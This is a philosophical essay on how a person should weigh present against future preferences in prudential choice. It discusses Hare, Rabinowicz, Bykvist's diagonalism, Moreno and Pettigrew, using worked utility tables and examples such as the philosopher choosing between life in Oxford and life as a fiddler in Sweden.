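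The weaker reading fits well with a criticism of Hare's moral argument. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, credits G. F. Schueler and Ingmar Persson with noticing that preferences about different situations don't conflict, so there is nothing to balance. Nora's two conditional preferences are about different situations, so they don't conflict either. But an ideal does conflict with an acquired preference, because the ideal applies whatever the person becomes. This would explain why deference seems right for tastes and not for ideals.

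Hare needed a conflict because a moral judgement has to give the same answer for every position. In *What if I were in his shoes?* (1996), Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg looked for that answer in the single preference that departs least from all the separate ones, which on the ordinary measure of distance is their average. But a person thinking about her own future doesn't need a single preference, because she can want different things for the different people she might become.

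The weaker principle still handles ideals badly, because Hare weighs them by strength like any other preferences. Suppose the nobleman's wish to give away the land has a strength of 6. If his later wish to keep it would have a strength of 5, then on balance he should want it given away. If the later wish would have a strength of 9, he should want to keep it. This implies that the greedier he expects to become, the less he should try to stop himself, though he would surely draw the opposite conclusion.

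Some future preferences also seem to deserve no weight at all. Rabinowicz says that he would wish to cause pain if he were a sadist, but that knowing this doesn't make him wish to cause pain in the event that he becomes one. A defender of Hare could reply that he does have this wish but that his other wishes outweigh it. According to Chappell's test, a person whose desire is merely outweighed is still sorry that it goes unfulfilled. Rabinowicz might be sorry that his sadistic self felt frustrated, but he wouldn't be sorry that nobody got hurt. His sorrow at the frustration would be sympathy with someone's suffering, which is the case Hare's argument fits best, and it doesn't require sharing the sadist's preference.

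Perhaps the principle should ignore corrupt preferences. Rabinowicz thinks it needs some such qualification, but a workable one is hard to find. If a person's present self decides which preferences are corrupt, the nobleman can dismiss his later preferences as corrupt, and the principle no longer constrains him. Hare borrowed a more neutral test from Richard Brandt, which keeps the preferences that would survive full exposure to logic and the facts. But a landowner's preferences could pass this test. He might know exactly how the peasants live and still prefer to keep his estate, and then the young nobleman would have to defer to him.

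Daskal defends a restricted version of Hare's argument, but is undecided whether conditional reflection holds for preferences at all. He is unsure whether people can take a critical distance from their preferences, as he thinks they can from their tendencies to prescribe. Hare thought they could not.

Hare was unsure how to treat preferences about other times, which he called now-for-then preferences. Now-for-now preferences concern the time at which a person has them. In *Moral Thinking* he proposes that a prudent person should want above all to satisfy the preferences she has now about the present and those she will have at each later time about that time. This would exclude the ideals of both Bykvist and the nobleman. But Hare called the matter unfinished business, and he believed that a full account would give weight to all preferences.

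Excluding ideals would be easier to justify if only experiences mattered, because a person's attitude at the time plausibly determines how good an experience is for her. Replying to a critic in *Odwracanie ról* (roughly, "Reversing roles"), Rabinowicz (2010) attributes to Hare the view that only experiences matter. He objects that this is merely Hare's private opinion, and so cannot determine how widely the principle applies. The view also fits poorly with *Moral Thinking*, where Hare counts it as an advantage of his theory that it can give weight to a preference for ordinary life over life in a machine that provides a stream of pleasant illusions.

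### Deference as a requirement of rationality

Rabinowicz suggests that even if conditional reflection isn't true because of what words mean, it could still be a requirement of rationality, at least for people who are ideally "self-integrated and self-confident". People can have irrational attitudes, so this version doesn't imply that the nobleman's request is unintelligible, only that there is something wrong with him for making it.

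One reason to accept such a requirement is self-concern. Rabinowicz says the principle expresses the care that every well-integrated person has for herself, including in situations that may never arise. He doubts that this care extends to imagining being somebody else, which is a problem for Hare's ethics. That doubt doesn't affect Nora's case, because the old woman who loves quiet would be Nora herself.

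But caring about someone doesn't require wanting whatever she would want. A father can hope, because he loves his daughter, that she will be kept out of casinos if she ever becomes a gambler. Bykvist can care about his future self in the same way, and so want that self to be honest.

Another reason comes from an analogy with belief. Suppose a person knows that she would believe something if a certain situation arose. Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle requires her to believe it already, on the condition that the situation arises. He showed that if she violates this principle and thinks the situation has some chance of arising, a bookmaker can offer her a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that she will accept and that will lose her money whatever happens. Rabinowicz has suggested that a similar argument might work for preferences. Such an argument could apply to Nora's brother, because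 he has a real chance of coming to love quiet. It would not help Hare's ethics, because there is no chance that one person will come to occupy exactly another person's position.

The argument could go like this. Nora's brother has a place reserved on the lane, to be used only if he comes to love quiet. For £10, a dealer offers to exchange it for a reservation among the bars on the same condition. He accepts, because he now prefers to live among the bars even if he comes to love quiet. If he acquires that taste, he will want the lane and pay another £10 to reverse the exchange, which will leave him with his original reservation and £20 poorer. If he never acquires it, he will use neither reservation and be £10 poorer.

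The brother can avoid this loss without giving up his conditional preference. If he foresees that he would reverse the exchange, he can keep his first £10, since it would buy nothing. Or he can refuse to pay for any exchange he could later reverse, which is the kind of precaution Parfit's nobleman takes. So an overruling preference can be expensive for someone who doesn't plan ahead, but this doesn't show that the preference is irrational.

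Rabinowicz's phrase "self-confident" may explain more than either argument. Nora can sensibly defer to a later preference if she trusts the process that would produce it, for instance because she would have spent several years learning what each street is like. The nobleman expects wealth and habit to change his mind, and he has no reason to trust them. Each may be right about their own case, which suggests that deference is often sensible but isn't a general requirement of reason.

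### If deference is optional

If deference is optional, a person's conditional preferences can follow her later self on some matters and her present self on others. This helps with two cases in which following only present or only future preferences gave unsatisfactory results. Erik can now prefer to stay at home at ninety, given that he will dislike roller coasters then. If Fernando regards giving to charity as an ideal, he can prefer that 10% of his pension go to charity, even given that he comes to want his children to have it.

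It doesn't follow that this would be better for Fernando himself. His ideals and the nobleman's mainly concern other people, and fulfilling an admirable ideal isn't always good for the person who has it, as with Korva and vegetarianism. A guide to prudence should count only ideals about the person's own life. Bykvist's wish to be healthy is one of these, and his wish to be honest may be another.

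When people have such ideals, though, conditional preferences face a difficulty that present preferences also face. Suppose the philosopher choosing between Oxford and Sweden has an ideal of living by her intellect. She may now prefer Oxford even given that she comes to love fiddling and would be bored by philosophy. She would then be judging the fiddler's life by an ideal she would not have while living it. The fiddler might have an ideal of living for music, and might prefer the folk fiddler's life even given a philosopher's tastes. Each would then overrule the other, and if the philosopher's ideals prevail, it is only because she has to choose today.

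## Bykvist's view: judge each life by the attitudes held while living it

A woman could become a philosopher in Oxford or a fiddler in Sweden, and in each life she might judge both lives by ideals she would not hold in the other. Bykvist avoids this conflict by judging each of a person's possible lives only by the attitudes she would have while living it. The woman's attitudes as a philosopher determine how good that life would be for her, but they don't affect how good the fiddler's life would be, which depends on the attitudes she would have as a fiddler.

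Bykvist had argued for similar views before. His 1998 dissertation, *Changing preferences*, is about preference utilitarianism, the theory that preferences determine the value of outcomes and so what we ought to do. There he rejects theories on which our duties can depend on how well an outcome matches preferences that people don't have in that outcome. In 2006 he made the corresponding claim about prudence, that what matters is how you feel about a life while you are leading it, not how you would have felt about it if you had never led it.

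### Favouring a life and preferring it

Bykvist's 2007 argument for this view depends on the difference between favouring something and preferring it to an alternative. To favour something is to have a positive attitude towards it, which can show in trying to bring it about, being glad of it or seeing it in a good light. Most people prefer not having a headache to having one, but they feel neutral about not having one and dislike having one. If satisfying any preference were positively good for people, they could improve their lives by acquiring wishes not to have headaches and then not having any. So Bykvist thinks what is good for a person is what she favours.

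For whole lives, this becomes a principle he calls World-Bound Well-Being, according to which a life is good for a person if and only if she would favour it while living it.

The principle doesn't settle which of two good lives is better, and it seems natural to leave that to her preferences. In a 2010 paper on the same problem, Bykvist does so with a principle called Comparative Endorsement, which says that one life is better for a person than another only if she would prefer it while living at least one of the two. This requirement looks modest, since it allows her to prefer the worse life while living one of the two and doesn't imply that whatever she prefers is better.

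The two principles contradict each other all the same. Suppose Ruth could become a nun or a gardener. As a nun she would be neutral about her own life and would dislike the worldliness of a gardener's. As a gardener she would like her life, but she would admire the nun's even more. In Bykvist's grid, his numbers for a case of this kind are:

| Attitudes held while living as | Towards the nun's life | Towards the gardener's life |
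|---|---|---|
| Nun | 0 | −2 |
| Gardener | 8 | 6 |

The contradiction follows in five steps:

1. As a nun, Ruth would not favour her own life (0). By World-Bound Well-Being, the nun's life would not be good for her.
2. As a gardener, she would favour her own life (6), so the gardener's life would be good for her.
3. A life that is good for someone is better for her than a life that isn't. So the gardener's life is better for Ruth.
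4. By Comparative Endorsement, she must then prefer the gardener's life while living at least one of the two.
5. But as a nun she prefers the nun's life (0 against −2), and as a gardener she prefers it too (8 against 6). So the gardener's life is not better for her, which contradicts step 3.

The argument relies only on the signs of the numbers and their order within each row, so it would hold even if nobody could compare the strength of Ruth's feelings between the two lives.

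In 2007 Bykvist derived the contradiction from a different principle, Dominance. According to Dominance, one life is better for a person than another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she led. This implies that the nun's life is better for Ruth, although she would be indifferent to it and would like being a gardener.

One might reply that Ruth the gardener can't know what the convent would be like for her. If she knew that she would feel nothing for the life while living it, she might stop admiring it, and the 8 would disappear. Bykvist accepts this reply where an attitude is conditional on its own persistence. But Ruth may think that a life of prayer is a high calling whether or not she would warm to it. Her admiration is then an ideal, and learning how she would feel as a nun gives her no reason to give it up. The principles are supposed to hold for everyone, so one case like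 hers is enough to show that one of them is false.

### Looking for one standard

Ruth's possible selves may disagree only because their attitudes are imperfect. Better information and reasoning would still leave differences of character, but a theorist could guarantee agreement by counting only the attitudes Ruth would have if she cared only about what is objectively worthwhile. Bykvist points out that her attitudes would then make no difference, because the objective values would already have settled which life was best. Her attitudes couldn't break ties either, since someone who cared only about objective worth would be indifferent between two equally worthy lives.

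Another response is to say that lives are good or bad only relative to a set of attitudes. The nun's life is better for Ruth relative to either set, but neither life is good relative to the nun's attitudes, and both are good relative to the gardener's. These judgements are consistent, but they only describe the grid and don't answer Ruth's question about which life would be better for her. Bykvist regards this kind of relativism as a last resort.

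He also considers letting a person's actual preferences decide. If "actual" means the preferences she has in whichever life she ends up leading, then which life is better for her depends on her choice. In the marriage case, this view implies that married life is better for the woman while she is single, but would no longer be better if she married. Bykvist objects that a life cannot be better for someone if it would not be better for her to lead it. The view also makes deliberation circular, just as the rule of following one's future preferences does.

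A theorist could instead judge every alternative by the preferences people have in the actual world. This gives a fixed answer. But if the philosopher does go to Oxford, the tastes she acquires there will determine how good her life in Sweden would have been, however much Sweden would have changed her. The theorist also could not assess two lives that a child might have led if her parents had conceived her, because a child who never exists has no actual preferences.

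Counting the attitudes of all a person's possible selves doesn't help either, because it can rate a life she would hate as equal to one she would love. Suppose she could live life A or life B. If she lived A, she would detest both lives (−20 each), and if she lived B, she would love both (20 each). Each life gets −20 from one self and 20 from the other, so both score zero.

How totals of this kind rank two lives can also depend, oddly, on how she would feel about them in a third. Suppose that, whichever of two lives she led, she would be neutral about the first and favour the second at 20. The second is clearly better for her, and its total is 40 against 0. Now add a third life, in which she would favour the first at 50 and the second at 5. The totals become 50 for the first and 45 for the second, which reverses their order.

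### The numbers on the diagonal

Bykvist keeps World-Bound Well-Being and gives up Dominance. To compare two lives, he takes the attitude the person would have towards the first while living the first, and the attitude she would have towards the second while living the second. In the grid, these are the numbers on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The better life is the one with the higher number. This is diagonalism, and it gives a definite verdict in all three of his cases:

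| Case | Attitude to each life while living it | Better life |
|---|---|---|
| Career | Philosopher 0, fiddler 8 | Fiddler |
| Marriage | Married −2, unmarried 6 | Unmarried |
| Nun or gardener | Nun 0, gardener 6 | Gardener |

The verdicts don't depend on which life she ends up leading. If the philosopher goes to Oxford, it remains true that the fiddler's life would have been better for her, even though she will be glad she isn't living it. The verdicts can change with how strongly she would feel about each life while living it. If she would rate her life in Oxford at 9 rather than feel neutral about it, the philosopher's life would be the better one, although in each life she would still prefer that life to the other.

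A drawback of the theory is that a life can be better for Ruth even if she would never prefer it. Bykvist thinks we should accept this. Someone might detest both lives if she lived the first, but love both if she lived the second. She wouldn't prefer one to the other in either life, so Comparative Endorsement implies that neither is better for her. This is very hard to believe, which supports Bykvist's view.

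Another problem with Dominance is that it can rank lives in a circle. Suppose there are three possible lives, A, B and C. Living A, a person would rank C first, then A, then B. Living B, she would rank A first, then B, then C. Living C, she would rank B first, then C, then A. She would therefore prefer A to B whether she was living A or B, B to C whether she was living B or C, and C to A whether she was living C or A. Dominance implies that A is better for her than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Although her preferences within each life are consistent, each life is worse for her than one of the others, so a prudent person would have no best life to choose.

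### Comparing feelings across lives

In the three cases in the table, diagonalism needs only the signs of the person's attitudes, because it compares a life that she would favour with one that she would disfavour or feel neutral about. The usual complaint about such theories, that nobody can measure how strongly one possible self feels against how strongly another does, therefore doesn't apply here. Strengths matter when she would favour both lives or disfavour both.

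Bykvist thinks we compare the strength of different people's attitudes all the time, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He also shows how to define favouring in terms of preference. A person is indifferent towards something if she is indifferent between its being the case and its not being the case, and she favours whatever she prefers to something she is indifferent towards. To tell whether the fiddler favours her life more than the philosopher favours hers, we would compare how strongly each prefers her life to something she is indifferent towards. A rival who uses only preferences would also have to compare their strength across lives, or else have little to say when they conflict. So the difficulty of making these comparisons is not an objection to diagonalism in particular, though Bykvist doesn't explain how to measure the strength of the preferences.

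Even the signs can be less informative than they look. In the marriage case, the −2 for married life may reflect the woman's new perfectionism more than the marriage itself. Her easygoing single self would give the same marriage an 8. Part of the case for staying single is therefore that it would keep her easy to please. Bykvist assumes that the attitudes in each life are equally informed, rational and autonomous, which excludes contentment produced by ignorance or manipulation but not by low standards. A person's preference for being hard to please counts in the comparison only if she would also have it in the life she is judging.

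### McKerlie on regret and frustrated preferences

Diagonalism implies that the same woman should stay single, even though she will then wish she were married. In a 2007 comment on the article about prudence, Dennis McKerlie argued that regret makes a life worse. His example is a man who is satisfied with his career but deeply regrets never writing the book that would have expressed his best ideas.

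Bykvist replies that the numbers in the grid already reflect regret, because they represent attitudes towards a life as a whole. The man's number for a life with the career represents how he feels about having that career together with his regret. If the regret spoils his life for him, the number will be low, and subtracting more would count the regret twice.

He also shows what goes wrong if we do subtract it. On a simple version, a life's value is the person's attitude towards it, minus the amount by which she would rather have had the best alternative. This doesn't change the ranking in the marriage case. Single life gets 6 − 2 = 4 and married life gets −2 − 2 = −4, because her preference for the other life is equally strong whichever she chooses. But suppose someone would love her life at 20 and can imagine a blissful life, which nobody could give her, that she would rate at 100. Her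 present life then scores 20 − 80 = −60. Suppose also that in her only real alternative she would be neutral about her life and would merely wish for her present one at 20. That life scores 0 − 20 = −20. Because she can imagine the blissful life, the life she loves counts as bad, and as worse than one she would be neutral about.

McKerlie also suggested that frustrated comparative preferences may be bad in themselves for a person, whether or not they cause regret. Bykvist first takes this to mean that a preference for one life over another is frustrated whenever the person doesn't get the preferred life. Someone living her favourite of a hundred lives would then have a great many frustrated preferences, for the second over the third, the third over the fourth, and so on, none of which is a reason to pity her. He raises the same objection to counting frustrated favourings as bad, since she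 would then be worse off for every other life she also liked.

It is more sensible to say that a preference is frustrated only when she gets the life she likes less instead of the one she likes more. Bykvist asks how the absence of a higher-ranked life could make things worse if it causes no unwanted feelings of regret. This is less persuasive, because on his own account an attitude can consist in how a person acts or evaluates things, without any feeling. If getting what she favours can be good for her without her feeling anything, missing what she prefers might be bad for her in the same way. He would do better to repeat his point about regret. The single woman's 6 is her attitude to her whole life, including the fact that she isn't married. If being unmarried mattered more to her, the number would be lower.

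### Periods of a single life

In 2022 Bykvist extended the idea to periods of one life and named it diagonalism. A period is good for a person to the extent that she favours it during that period. One argument for this relies on the widely held view that what is good for someone must "resonate" with her, meaning roughly that she must find it attractive or engaging. A period to which she is indifferent throughout doesn't resonate with her, even if she looks back on it fondly later.

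Another advantage of diagonalism is that it doesn't require her to have attitudes at one age towards her life at another. A small child may be unable to form any attitude towards her adult life, and in old age she may no longer remember being a child. Diagonalism can still be used to compare the two periods, because it relies only on her attitude towards each at the time.

In Bykvist's view, attitudes towards other times still matter, but they affect how good the whole life is without making any particular period better or worse. In one of his examples, a writer falls into a coma just after finishing her greatest work, and the book is then published as she wanted. This makes her life better, although she isn't better off while unconscious. In another, an artist is too depressed to value her achievements but comes to appreciate them when she is older. This also improves her life, but it doesn't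 make the period of depression any less bad. He also thinks people care about the order of events. For example, he prefers a relationship that starts badly and ends well to one that starts well and ends badly, and no single moment of the relationship could satisfy that preference.

He leaves open how much such attitudes count compared with those a person has about her own time. Their weight may depend on how long she held them, how they arose, and how closely her earlier and later selves are connected psychologically.

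Moreno thinks diagonalism is mistaken about how good each period is. In her grid for the adventurous youth and the quiet old age, diagonalism compares 10 with 7, but she thinks there are two other sums worth doing:

| What the sum includes | Youth | Old age |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the period while living it (diagonalism) | 10 | 7 |
| All attitudes held during the period | 10 − 5 = 5 | −3 + 7 = 4 |
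| All attitudes held towards the period | 10 − 3 = 7 | −5 + 7 = 2 |

To explain them, Moreno imagines someone who receives a watch and a ring when she is young and keeps both for life. When young, she loves the watch (10) and dislikes the ring (−5), but in old age she dislikes the watch (−3) and loves the ring (7). Together, the two objects have a value of 5 for her while she is young, and the ring has a value of 2 over her whole life. Neither total comes from comparing the watch in her youth with the ring in her old age while ignoring the other two scores.

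Periods of life are more confusing than rings, because a person has attitudes both about a period and during it. Moreno therefore distinguishes how well off a person is during a period from how good the period is for her. The first depends on everything she cares about at the time, and the second on everything she ever feels about the period. If a young woman really minds that she will have a quiet old age, Moreno sees no good reason to exclude this from an assessment of how well off she is in her youth.

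Bykvist gives a counterexample to judging a period of life by adding up everything the person cares about at the time. Someone has a miserable youth (−2) but looks forward to her later life (2). When it comes, she loves it (4) but hates to think of her youth (−4). Her attitudes in each period add up to zero, although her life has surely improved. Moreno answers that the later period is better for her, since her attitudes towards it add up to 6 and those towards her youth to −6. But she may be no better off in it, because the hope of something better made life worth living when she was young, and the memory of those years now reduces her happiness.

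This answer is hard to accept if we imagine the case in detail. A woman who loves her present life and sometimes thinks bitterly about her youth is usually much better off than a miserable young woman with hopes. Moreno explains this reaction by saying that we tend to imagine the attitudes towards other times as weaker than stipulated or, like the young woman's love of grapes, as not about those times at all. If the young self dislikes quiet only in that she wouldn't want it now, and the old self feels the same way about adventure, they don't disagree, and each will happily let the other decide how to spend her own time. Moreno agrees that in that case only the numbers on the diagonal matter.

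Her objection applies less easily to choices between possible lives. In her example both periods take place, so the young woman dislikes something that will happen to her. If the philosopher goes to Oxford, there is no fiddler's life for her to object to. And because prudence concerns a whole life, it matters less whether a wish about old age counts in youth, in old age or at no particular time. Both of Moreno's sums give a lifetime total of 9 (5 + 4 or 7 + 2), and Bykvist agrees that attitudes towards other times should affect the total somehow. On prudence, they now disagree only about how much weight to give those attitudes.

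### The difference from conditional preferences

Diagonalism uses the attitude a person would have while living a life, whereas a conditional preference is an attitude she has now. Bykvist doesn't propose conditional preferences as a standard in either the 2007 or the 2022 paper. He discusses conditional attitudes only when considering those that depend on their own persistence, and in 2022 he assumes that the attitudes in his grid are unconditional.

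Diagonalism and conditional preferences can give opposite answers. If Nora's brother is certain to come to love quiet wherever he lives, the lane is better for him according to diagonalism, but his conditional preference is for the bars. Nora would agree with diagonalism in his position because her conditional preference is deferential. So would anyone with a deferential conditional preference whose tastes will change in the same way whatever she chooses. Both of her possible lives then contain the same preference set, so judging each life by how she would feel while living it gives the ranking in that set.

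Agreement is harder to get when a person would have different preferences in each life. Suppose Nora's tastes will depend on which house she chooses. If she lives near the bars, she will go on loving noise and will favour her life with a strength of 6. If she lives on the lane, she will come to love quiet and will favour her life with a strength of 9. Diagonalism implies that the lane is better for her, but today she prefers living near the bars with her present tastes to living on the lane with a taste for quiet.

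In her conditional preferences, Nora still defers completely to her future selves about which house to live in, but not about how strong the preference is. For her present attitudes to match diagonalism here, she would also have to rank a life higher the more she would favour it while living it. Someone can consistently defer to each of her future selves about which house suits that self without thinking that the most enthusiastic self has the best life.

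A person using diagonalism only has to predict how she would feel about a life if she lived it, and she can ask people who have lived that way. She does not have to form a present attitude towards a life she can barely imagine. But her present view has no special authority, even if she has thought about it carefully.

It isn't clear that Bykvist's arguments justify ignoring the brother's view. In 2007, Bykvist dismisses only the attitudes of selves who never lead the life in question, and he avoids the problem of earlier attitudes by supposing that a person's attitudes never change during a life. But the brother will lead whichever life he chooses, and his present preference will be part of that life. On the 2022 account, an earlier wish about a later time can make the whole life better if it comes true. Bykvist's wish to be honest in the future could count in this way. If the account also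 covered conditional attitudes, living among the bars could be better for the brother in one respect, because he wanted it for himself even if he came to love quiet. That would have to be weighed against the years he would spend hating the noise.

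## Which choices conditional preferences settle

If Nora's brother is certain to come to love quiet wherever he lives, he will end up with one of two option-preference pairs, the bars with a taste for quiet or the lane with a taste for quiet. He already has a conditional preference between these two, so he can act on it. He needn't consider life with a taste for noise, because he won't have that taste in either place.

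Conditional preferences also settle the choice when a person can predict a change in her preferences that doesn't depend on what she chooses. She will have the same preference set whichever option she takes, so her preferences conditional on having that set rank all her options.

### When the change is coming anyway

Suppose Erik is sure he will live to ninety, and thinks there is a 0.3 chance that he will still like roller coasters then and a 0.7 chance that he won't. On a scale where declining the offer is worth 0, he now values the trip at 10 given that he will still like them, and at −6 given that he won't. Both figures take the £50 into account.

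| | Still likes rides (0.3) | No longer likes rides (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the trip | 10 | −6 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

Accepting is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−6) = −1.2, and declining is worth 0, so Erik should decline. He should accept only if the chance that he will still like rides is above 0.375.

Erik doesn't have to believe that a ninety-year-old at home is equally well off with or without a love of thrills, though the two zeros in the bottom row seem to imply it. He may think it would be wonderful to still love thrills at ninety, and add 100 to both numbers in the left-hand column. Accepting is then worth 0.3 × 110 + 0.7 × (−6) = 28.8, and declining is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30, so declining is still ahead by 1.2. Adding the same amount to both numbers in a column never changes this gap, because it changes the value of both options equally.

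For any two options x and y, and two preference sets R and S that are equally likely whichever option he takes:

V(x) − V(y) = P(R) × [V(x and R) − V(y and R)] + P(S) × [V(x and S) − V(y and S)]

Each bracket contains a difference between two options given the same preference set, so Erik only needs to know how much he prefers one option to the other under each condition. He doesn't need to know whether it is better to have R or S.

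He does have to measure the two differences on the same scale. If the 10 in the table should really be a 20, accepting is worth 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (−6) = 1.8, and he should pay for the trip. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) distinguishes level comparisons, which concern which of two people is better off, from unit comparisons, which concern which of them gains or loses more. When a man gives $5 towards a mosquito net for a child in a malarial region, he loses less than the child gains, and someone could know this without knowing how well off either of them is. Erik needs a unit comparison between his two conditions, but no level comparison. If he preferred the same option under both conditions, he wouldn't need the unit comparison either.

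This depends on the probabilities being the same whichever option he takes. Suppose that looking forward to the trip would help preserve his taste for thrills, raising its probability from 0.3 to 0.32. With the numbers in the table, accepting is now worth −0.88, so he should still decline. But if he adds 100 to the left-hand column because he thinks it is good to love thrills at ninety, accepting is worth 31.12 and declining is worth 30, so he should accept. That opinion now determines what he should do, because accepting makes him slightly more likely to keep a taste he is glad to have.

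### When the change depends on the choice

When the philosopher chooses between Oxford and Sweden, her choice completely determines her preferences. Of the four option-preference pairs, only two are possible: the philosopher's life with the philosopher's preferences, or the fiddler's life with the fiddler's preferences. Her conditional preferences never compare these two, because each falls under a different condition.

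She might value the four pairs like this today:

| | With the philosopher's preferences | With the fiddler's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Philosopher's life | 10 | 3 |
| Fiddler's life | 6 | 5 |

Or she might value them like this:

| | With the philosopher's preferences | With the fiddler's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Philosopher's life | 5 | 8 |
| Fiddler's life | 1 | 10 |

These numbers all represent what she thinks now, unlike those in Bykvist's attitude grid. Her conditional preferences are the same in both tables: she prefers the philosopher's life by 4 given the philosopher's preferences, and the fiddler's life by 2 given the fiddler's. But in the first table the pairs she can have are worth 10 and 5, so she should go to Oxford, and in the second they are worth 5 and 10, so she should go to Sweden.

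The second table is the first with 5 subtracted from each number in the left column and 5 added to each number in the right. Such a shift never affects a conditional preference, since it changes both numbers in a column equally, but a large enough shift can always reverse the order of two pairs in different columns. So when each option brings its own preference set, a person's conditional preferences are compatible with every possible answer, even if she has formed them carefully or knows exactly how strong they are.

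If she chooses the life that she prefers by the wider margin given the preferences that come with it, she can end up with a pair she values less. Under this rule, she would choose Oxford, by 4 against 2. She would also choose Oxford in the second table, where she would give up a pair she values at 10 for one she values at 5.

If she knew for certain what she would come to prefer, she would only have to say which of the two attainable pairs was better. If she is uncertain, she needs the levels of the pairs and a common unit to calculate what each choice is worth. Suppose that if she goes to Sweden, there is a 0.2 chance that she keeps the philosopher's preferences. Sweden is then worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.2 in the first table and 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 in the second.

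In the marriage case, conditional preferences seem at first to give even worse guidance. Suppose the woman's are deferential, and that she values the pairs as follows:

| | With perfectionist standards | With easygoing standards |
|---|---|---|
| Married | 2 | 9 |
| Unmarried | 6 | 7 |

She prefers to be unmarried given perfectionist standards and married given easygoing ones. But marriage would make her a perfectionist, and staying single would keep her easygoing, so she can have neither of the combinations she prefers. She has to choose between being a married perfectionist and being single and easygoing. With these numbers, she should stay single, by 7 to 2. If she added 6 to each number in the left-hand column, her conditional preferences would be the same, but she should marry, by 8 to 7.

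Pettigrew describes a would-be novelist, Cheragh, in the same position. Writing her novel would raise her literary standards so much that she would wish she had never written it. If she didn't write it, she would keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and wish she had written it.

Conditional preferences can still help such people look for better options. If the woman could marry without becoming a perfectionist, she would be easygoing whether she married or stayed single, and she already prefers marriage on that condition. So she has a reason to find out whether the perfectionism is avoidable, even though her conditional preferences don't settle what she should do if it isn't.

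It may seem that the choice would at least be settled if she preferred the same option under both conditions. Suppose she holds marriage sacred, and prefers it whatever her standards:

| | With perfectionist standards | With easygoing standards |
|---|---|---|
| Married | 3 | 9 |
| Unmarried | 1 | 7 |

Marriage is better by 2 in each column, but the pairs she can have are worth 3 if she marries and 7 if she doesn't. She would be wrong to reason that, since she prefers marriage either way, she should marry. A learner driver could argue in the same way that she shouldn't practise, since she would rather not whether she is going to pass her test or fail it. She would be ignoring that practice makes her more likely to pass.

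### The missing value

To choose between Oxford and Sweden, the philosopher needs to assign a value to acquiring each set of preferences. This value is the term V(R), which Bradley's formula subtracts.

On Bradley's measure, Nora's score for the house on the lane, given a taste for quiet, is 6, and her score for the house by the bars, given her present tastes, is 5. If her tastes depended on which house she bought, she might wrongly conclude that she should buy the one on the lane. But the 6 leaves out how much she dreads coming to love quiet. Once she includes the values of the two preference sets, the house by the bars scores 7 and the house on the lane scores −2.

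The scores of 6 and 5 depend on her being equally likely to live in either house, whatever happens to her tastes. If the house were certain to determine her tastes, both scores would be 0, and the two houses would differ only in the values of the preference sets that came with them.

A person can ignore V(R) when the change in her preferences doesn't depend on her choice, because V(R) then adds the same amount to every option. When the change depends entirely on her choice, only V(R) distinguishes the options.

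Nora can choose because she has a view about all four pairs. The philosopher may have no such view. She has never lived in Sweden or cared much about folk music, so she may be unable to say whether a fiddler who loves fiddling has a better life than a philosopher who loves philosophy. She would like to work out the missing values from something else.

### Comparing how strongly possible selves would feel

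She could try to predict how strongly she would favour each life while living it, and value each pair accordingly. Diagonalism is the view that lives should be judged this way. Pettigrew also takes her present self's preferences into account, by taking a weighted average of the utilities that her different selves assign to an outcome, where a utility is a number that represents how strongly a person wants something.

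He illustrates the method with Aneri's choice between conservation and the police. She now gives police work a utility of 3 and conservation 5, and these utilities will stay the same if she chooses conservation. If she joins the police, she will come to give police work 10 and conservation 1. Let α be the weight of her present self and 1 − α the weight of her future self. Joining the police scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation scores 5, so she should join the police if α is less than 5/7.

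This answer depends on the scale on which she measures her future utilities. As with temperature, the choice of zero and unit is arbitrary. If utilities of 10 and 1 represent her attitudes as a police officer, 7 and −2 represent them equally well, since she still prefers police work by 9. But if α is 0.6, the choice between these pairs changes what she should do. With the first pair, joining the police scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.8, and Aneri should join. With the second, it scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 7 = 4.6, and she should go into conservation.

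When the same selves will exist whatever a person does, their scales need only a common unit, because moving one self's zero adds the same amount to every option. When her choice affects which selves will exist, as Aneri's does, the scales also need a common zero. Pettigrew proves this for his own theory and notes that it also applies to a government whose policies will change what its citizens value. His result matches the one for conditional preferences, although he adds up the attitudes of several selves and the philosopher's tables contain only her present attitudes.

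Even within one self, we need a way to assign utilities to outcomes. The usual method, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses gambles. Suppose someone gives her best outcome a utility of 10 and her worst a utility of 0. If she would be equally happy with a third outcome for certain or a gamble with a 75% chance of the best and a 25% chance of the worst, the third outcome has a utility of 7.5. Pettigrew quotes the economist John Harsanyi, who observed that a person who has risked his life escaping from a despotic country to get a university education must value that education very highly.

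Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, objects that measuring value with gambles gives the wrong answer when risk is part of what makes an experience valuable. Mountaineers don't want to fall, but they would find a climb on which nobody could fall different and less valuable. Moving to Sweden to become a fiddler may be like this. To measure its value with gambles, the philosopher has to imagine that success is guaranteed, and then she is no longer considering the adventure that attracted her. She could describe the outcome as success after a real risk of failure, but Randell thinks this puts back the risk that the method is supposed to keep separate from the outcomes.

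The objection gives the philosopher a good reason to distrust an exact number for Sweden, but a weaker reason to doubt that desires have strengths at all. Pettigrew treats gambles as a fallible instrument for measuring desire, like a thermometer for temperature, and thinks the strength of a desire also shows in how much a person hopes for something and how disappointed she is if she doesn't get it.

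Putting two selves' utilities on one scale is harder. The crudest way is to assign each self's worst outcome a utility of 0 and her best outcome a utility of 1. On this rule, a person could lower the utility of her actual life just by imagining a more blissful one, because the imagined life would become the new 1 and her actual life would have to move down. A fiddler with a vivid imagination would then seem to love her life less than a philosopher with a dull one, even if they loved their lives equally.

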